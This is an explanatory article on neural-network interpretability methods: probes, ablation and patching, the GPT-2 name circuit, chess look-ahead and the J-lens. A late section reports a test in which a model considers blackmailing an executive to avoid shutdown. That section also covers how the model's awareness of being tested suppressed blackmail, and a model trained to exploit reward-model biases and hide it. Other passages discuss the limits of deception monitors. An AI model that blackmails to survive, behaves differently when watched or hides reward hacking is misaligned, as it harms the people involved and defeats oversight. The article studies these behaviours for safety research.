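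| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting information about broad part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. Probes also detected phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by deletion.

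These figures are for words left visible in BERT's input. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. A property that seems useless in one setting can therefore matter slightly in another.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion did almost as much damage. The procedure would also delete too much in the example network. After it deleted the direction h1 − h2, a probe could still recover "at least one input is on" from the remaining dimension, so the procedure would delete that dimension too and leave nothing. More precise deletion helps. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random deletion did more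 damage than Elazar and colleagues' method in two of three cases, but never more than the two newer methods in the title.

### The model that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as A4, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. When every game with one of the four possible opening moves was left out of training, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

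Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the error of about 27% on a network with random weights. An MLP probe reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on random weights. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Black discs are "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is to move. Recovering a disc's colour therefore requires an XOR of its mine/yours label and whose turn it is, which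 an MLP probe can compute and a linear probe cannot.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) added a baseline, the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input. A classifier given only which player had placed each disc, and not the later flips, reached 80%. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which is evidence that the model does track them.

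To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

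These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses its board representation, but they don't show that it always works out its moves from a complete board. Nanda and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to earlier layers. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions as expected, so they suggested that the model has more than one way to find legal moves.

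The model's representation of the board may also be less complete than the probes suggest. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to output the board. When the output was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the real board. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence more directly by checking whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games fails this test. Replacing even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones also makes it produce mostly invalid games. Yet Li and colleagues' MLP probes had labelled more than 90% of squares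 correctly in their championship model.

The version trained on random games is more coherent but not perfect. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. That is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models learned the board layout, so the basic finding does not depend on one model.

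### Probes for truth and other hidden knowledge

A probe that could detect when a model states something its own activations represent as false would be a useful safety monitor. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction. Garg checked this claim against baselines that use only the wording of the statements. On two datasets that compare numbers, wording alone predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so the success of a probe trained and tested on them is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on those datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. Wording therefore doesn't explain why the truth direction carries over to a different subject.

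In Garg's analysis, probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94% to 98%, but a text classifier scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations. Language models had written these conversations in role-play, specifically to reveal the user's attribute, so the scores don't show whether the probed model represents that attribute internally.

Conditions can also change after researchers train a probe, and a lower score then has two possible explanations. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed for how much evidence the studies contained in total. On a new distribution of data, the probe's score (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best score that any method could get from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg measures the share of the available range that a probe recovers:

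U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This share rose from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information about the target, and the network's representation had not worsened.

A probe for truth can't identify deception on its own, because the labels "true" and "false" don't distinguish false sentences written to mislead from those the model wrote by mistake or because the user asked for fiction. If the deceptive training examples all come from prompts that tell the model to lie, a text classifier might identify them from the prompt alone, as with the user attributes.

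A monitor also needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest replies. Out of a million replies, the probe would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000. Detection can be difficult even when the correct labels are certain. Cao and colleagues built a detector of illegal Othello moves that needs no labelled examples and relies on how far the activations shift between moves. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

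### Latent reasoning and patterns without a cause

Some language models do part of their reasoning without producing text. Coconut, for example, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before it answers. When Coconut had to follow links through a graph, these "latent thoughts" gave probability to several possible next steps, and the probability then shifted towards those that led to the target. This looked like breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. In another model, CODI, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts, as if the thoughts were a scratchpad.

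Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in a control model that had Coconut's training schedule but no feedback, with fixed, learned tokens in place of thoughts. The control showed the same search-like pattern, and its decoded thoughts matched intermediate arithmetic results more often than CODI's did. The patterns therefore cannot be evidence for the mechanisms researchers had proposed.

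They also removed the thoughts when testing the models, which gave these accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on a graph task, where the model performed almost as well without its latent thoughts. On arithmetic, removing them hurt performance badly. But a component can still influence a model that performs well without it. On the graph task, strongly amplifying the directions in Coconut's thoughts that most affected the loss changed its answers much more often than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues therefore treat influence as a matter of degree. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and six latent thoughts, and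 they acknowledge that such interventions can push a model into states it would not normally reach.

### What a positive or negative result justifies

A probe's success justifies the claim that a layer contains certain information, provided the probe scores clearly higher than is possible using the input's surface features, a network with random weights, or memorisation. Showing that the network uses the information also requires an intervention, as in the Othello experiments. Neither kind of evidence reveals the algorithm that computes the information. For example, a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT without showing how the model computes which discs flip.

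Negative results are harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues write that the model cannot be using the information if a probe does no better than chance, but this follows only if the probe can extract everything that the later layers can. A linear probe on the example network's raw inputs fails to read the XOR answer, even though the network later computes it from those inputs. In Othello, the linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

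If two inputs produce identical activations, as (0, 1) and (1, 0) do in the example network, no probe can distinguish them, and neither can any later layer that receives only the hidden values. Exact matches are unlikely in a large network, so a failed probe usually shows only that one type of classifier, trained on a given amount of data with one set of labels, could not read the property. Suppressing the property can support a stronger negative claim. As Ravichander and colleagues point out, if the network performs just as well without the property, it did not need that property for the task.

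## Interventions: which parts the network uses

To find out whether a network relies on a property or a component, researchers change the network's activations as it runs and measure how the output changes. Amnesic probing tests a property by deleting every direction from which a linear probe can read it. Ablation and activation patching test a component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

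Ablation and activation patching both start with a clean run, in which the network processes an input normally. The researcher then runs the same input again, but overwrites one component's activation and lets the later layers compute from the new value. The difference between the two outputs measures how much the component mattered. Ablation uses a fixed value, often zero or the component's average over many inputs, while activation patching uses the component's activation from a run on a different input, called the corrupted input.

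### Two ways to remove one neuron

In the example network, h2 is 1 for one of the four inputs and 0 for the others, so its average is 1/4. The output is y = h1 − 2 × h2, which gives these results.

| x1 | x2 | y, intact | y with h2 at 0 | y with h2 at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting h2 to zero makes only one answer wrong, which suggests that h2 matters only when both inputs are on. Setting it to its average makes every answer wrong, which suggests that it always matters. Which ablation does more damage depends on how damage is measured. Setting h2 to its average causes more wrong answers, but setting it to zero causes a larger average squared error, 1 compared with 0.75.

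Patching is a narrower test, because it can detect the use of information only if that information differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose the clean input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Copying h2 from the corrupted run into the clean run gives an output of 2, copying h1 gives −1, and only copying both gives 1. If the two inputs are instead (0, 1) and (1, 0), no patch has any effect, because both inputs produce the same hidden values.

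### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off at "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes such sentences. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

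The researchers took the same sentences but used three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then replaced a head's output with its average over these sentences, which removes information about which name is the answer but keeps the information that a name should come next. They did not use zero ablation because it gave noisy results and because later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant.

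They began at the output and worked backwards with a technique they called path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen later component. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. "Duplicate token heads" do this by attending to the first "John". "Induction heads" do it by attending to the word after the first "John", where "previous token heads" have left information about the name.
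2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition heads" collect this information and reduce the attention that the next group of heads pays to "John".
3. Three "name mover heads" attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The evidence for each step combines interventions with checks of what the heads do. For example, when given a name, a name mover head put it among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The last two classes are "negative name mover heads", which lower the score of the name they attend to, and "backup name mover heads", which take over copying if the main ones fail.

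When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this test faithfulness. A second test, completeness, removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference. The model therefore has other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

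The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead, as a control, gave 0.4%. This is good evidence for the account because the researchers had not used these sentences to find the circuit, although they admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

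These experiments show that the model uses the heads, and they support an outline of the algorithm for 15 sentence templates. The outline covers only attention heads, which leaves a large gap. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but when all of them were removed, the model could no longer do the task.

### Why 87% is not a property of the circuit alone

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. The original test had replaced the outputs of whole heads, but the circuit's description also specifies which heads send information to which. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections that the description leaves out, the scores rose substantially, to a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model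 did. They consider this worrying because ablating connections matches the original hypothesis best. Scores were lower when they patched in activations from individual three-name sentences instead of the average over those sentences, and when they ablated heads at every word instead of only where the circuit excludes them.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Converting first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit can behave quite unlike the model on some prompts even when the average is good.

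Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on what it is meant to explain, so tests can disagree without any of them measuring it badly. Their example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the network, while patching it from another input changes nothing. Whether it belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. For GPT-2, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should explain how the model predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name.

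### Networks that compensate for damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output changes the answer's logit when later layers are held as they were in the clean run. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change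 in response.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

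A small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because another component may compensate for its loss. In the extreme case, a backup outputs nothing until the main component is ablated, then replaces its output exactly. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, although the network needs one of them. Ablating both exposes the dependence, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

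Layers can partly cancel each other even in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of language models, the average was about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. The pattern develops during training, and changing the strength of a layer's contribution changes how much the next layer removes. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also reduces the correction that follows, which makes the total effect smaller. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup heads.

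### Looking ahead in chess

Interventions can also test whether a network uses a general method, such as working out future moves. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, when it picks a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a researcher can patch one square at a time.

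The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They made each corrupted position by changing one detail, such as adding a piece, and kept changes that greatly affected the strong network but hardly affected the weak one. This focuses the test on what the strong network does beyond simple pattern matching.

The third move in a puzzle is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In layer 10, patching the square where that move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues also found the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role, and patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random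 weights.

They also found that this information could reach the first move through one attention head in layer 12, which often passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

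These results make a strong case that the network uses information about a future move in these puzzles. They don't show what algorithm it uses, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network does compare several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though the amount of look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

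The original study included only puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles that it got wrong even though an intermediate layer had favoured the right move. The same interventions gave similar results, so the look-ahead was still working, but the last layers overrode it. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move.

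To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. The shift probably does more than uncover suppressed answers, because on a general set of puzzles it also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Even so, the study shows that a network can use a mechanism, meaning that disabling it changes the probabilities, and still choose a move the mechanism does not favour.

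### Patching a single direction

Because a feature is often a direction in activation space, researchers also patch single directions. If a and b are a layer's activations on two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) × v

which gives b the value that a has along v and leaves everything else unchanged. A method called distributed alignment search looks for directions whose patches change the output in the desired way.

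Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the network does not use. The direction combines a part that differs between the inputs but does not affect the output with a normally dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

The example network shows how this works if it includes h3 = ReLU(x1), the extra neuron with an output weight of zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and both outputs are 1. Patching from the first to the second along v = (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction that combines h1 and h3 equally, changes the second's hidden values to (1.5, 0, 0.5) and raises its output to 1.5. This wrongly suggests that the network uses information about which input is on. The original hidden values differ only in h3, which doesn't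 affect the output, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h1, which does affect it. Copying all three hidden values instead leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2, in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They don't reject the technique, because they also found a residual-stream direction for the same information, and it passed further tests of its role. They advise requiring more evidence than a changed output.

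Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because it can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger had helped develop distributed alignment search.

The example shows why the definition is hard to settle. One can also write h1 as half the sum of h1 + h3 and h1 − h3. Switching from one input to the other changes these two quantities by equal and opposite amounts, so one could say that the network uses both and their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description, but they think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain pairs that cancel exactly. On either description, switching inputs doesn't change the output in normal operation, and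 patching the whole layer confirms this.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

A similar problem affects attempts to locate facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored one layer's activation at one word to its value from the run without noise, and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. If it did, they inferred that the layer was involved in recalling the fact. They also changed facts by editing the weights of an MLP.

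The edit changes a weight matrix W to W + u × kᵀ. For an input x, this adds u to the output in proportion to k · x, which measures how closely x matches k. If k matches the model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower, u can push the answer towards "Rome" with little effect on unrelated inputs.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a model's weights can succeed in changing a fact whether or not tracing suggests that the fact is stored in those weights. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant route to the output. A successful edit therefore shows that the weights can change the answer, but not whether the model previously got the answer from them. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing a fact often failed to change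 other facts that should follow from it, as one might expect if the edit overrides an answer without changing the underlying knowledge.

### Three kinds of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such conclusions using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

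- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses? Ablation and patching can answer this for the prompts and changes that someone has tested.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, where a user tricked the model into complying, what change would have made it refuse?

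Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. A successful intervention also does not show that a mechanism is the only one, since several circuits may produce the same behaviour.

Researchers can test a counterfactual about a neural network by rerunning it on the same input with one activation changed. For the input (1, 1), setting h2 to zero gives an output of 2. The counterfactual must also specify what stays fixed. Holding later layers constant gives the direct effect, while letting them respond gives the total effect, and self-repair can make these very different. Counterfactuals about human concepts are harder to test. To rerun a model as if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must first know which activations represent that recognition.

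Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence in 50 interpretability papers. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used language that readers could take to mean more than the method supports. The most common case was an intervention described in counterfactual terms, for example a patching study that reports finding "the circuit" for a task or says that a component "encodes" something. The figure falls to 47% if using such a conventional phrase isn't enough by itself for a claim to count.

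Language models assigned the labels, people checked only part of the work, and the models agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes wording and doesn't mean the findings are unreliable. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain it.

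## Translating internal states into words

Probes and interventions test for properties that researchers have thought of in advance. Other techniques produce words that describe an activation, so they can point to properties nobody thought to look for. The simplest produce a ranked list of single words, and the most ambitious produce whole sentences.

### The logit lens

A language model scores possible next words by multiplying its final layer's output by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer's output, skipping the layers in between. If that earlier output already encodes the word the model will predict, the word often scores near the top.

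The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but tends to give meaningless fragments in early ones. It assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer does, and early layers often don't. The same mismatch occurs in the example network, whose final step, h1 − 2 × h2, combines a count (h1) with an excess (h2). Applied to the raw inputs, which are neither counts nor excesses, this step gives x1 − 2 × x2. The result is 1 for (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1), although the network outputs 1 in both cases.

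### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the missing layers with their average effect. They work at Anthropic, and they studied its Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The term being averaged is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. It gives the rate at which each number in the final residual stream at position t′ changes as each number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The readout for an activation h is then

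lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

where W is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling before its last step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top of the list shows which words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Replacing J(ℓ) with a matrix that changes nothing gives the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts matters because the slopes for a single prompt also reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening the "spider" direction might raise the score of "8". Over many unrelated prompts, such effects should mostly average out, leaving how the direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider".

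Averaging can also remove real effects. Suppose the example network's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising either input always raises h1 at a rate of 1. It raises h2 at a rate of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The J-lens therefore estimates h1 as x1 + x2 and h2 as half of that, and the final step gives zero for every input. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens treats the two inputs alike, but it misses their effect on the output, which is positive half the time and negative the other half. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the general point that the average favours directions whose effects stay consistent across positions and contexts.

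The tuned lens, an older alternative, applies a correction to each layer that is trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a prompt asking for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers, then "Mars" and "red" in the later ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from an early stage, so it did not show the intermediate step.

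### Changing an unspoken step

Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. To test whether the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of two tokens' vectors an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

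On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A further test applied the same swap to inputs that each asked a different question, for example about a country's capital, language or continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Results varied greatly by subject. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did.

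In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain unless the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. If these swaps worked without an intermediate step, both should take effect at about the same depth. For example, to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and never work out "France" first. Or the vectors for "France" and "Paris" could overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other.

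Overlap is an even less likely explanation for some other results. In one prompt, the model had to repeat its last choice, A, if the outcome had made it "happy" and switch to B if it was "sad". The J-lens listed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the answer, and swapping them reversed the choice in both directions. In another prompt, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night". Swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the word before the rhyme, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

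Arithmetic gives the clearest example of intermediate results appearing in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each value by another method, adding the difference between average activations for two numbers. Each change worked at about the depth where the J-lens had listed that value, so the order isn't just a product of the lens.

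### Variables without their steps

These experiments find variables and show that later layers use them, but they don't show how the model calculates one variable from another. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping out the J-lens vector of 21 changed the answer to the same sum, but swapping out those of 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The first addition therefore seems to happen where the J-lens can't detect it, and only its result appears in the list. Occasionally a step does appear. The list included "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

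A word's appearance in the list also doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

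A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the list of words. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the list. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the model's internal state changed the answer to 65 but did not change where it broke lines.

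### The J-space and what breaks without it

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of J-lens vectors, usually up to 25. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many brain processes at once. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, so most of what the model represents is outside it.

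That small share has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space, which carried only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

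They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

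### Unspoken thoughts in alignment tests

In a well-known test, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "black" (the first token of "blackmail"), then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

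Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for about 30 such words, including "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write these words, and what a model writes influences what it does next, so part of the effect may come from the altered text. But the 29% of original responses that didn't mention a test contained no blackmail either. The model still refused in most responses after the removal, often on ethical grounds.

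The J-lens also detected an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model exploited known biases in the systems that scored its answers and concealed this. "Reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words even when the model began to answer unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither. But this kind of training may keep its topic constantly active inside a model, so an objective that arose by accident could be harder to find.

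Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan. A well-practised behaviour might bypass it, as line-breaking does. The list is most useful to an auditor as a source of hypotheses to test.

### Single words, noise and later versions

The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token can express, and it lists them without showing how they relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", they might belong to one thought or several. Some lists make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether those reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise.

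To handle longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from the model's average activations just before each of about 12,700 words. It found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens became much worse as concepts got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and compares that direction with the activation.

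In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens misses what is there. *R-Lens* supports the second explanation. Its method, the R-lens, uses the same average as the J-lens but treats some parts of the network as fixed when calculating the slopes, so fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens found it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction, so the R-lens improves more than the readability of the output.

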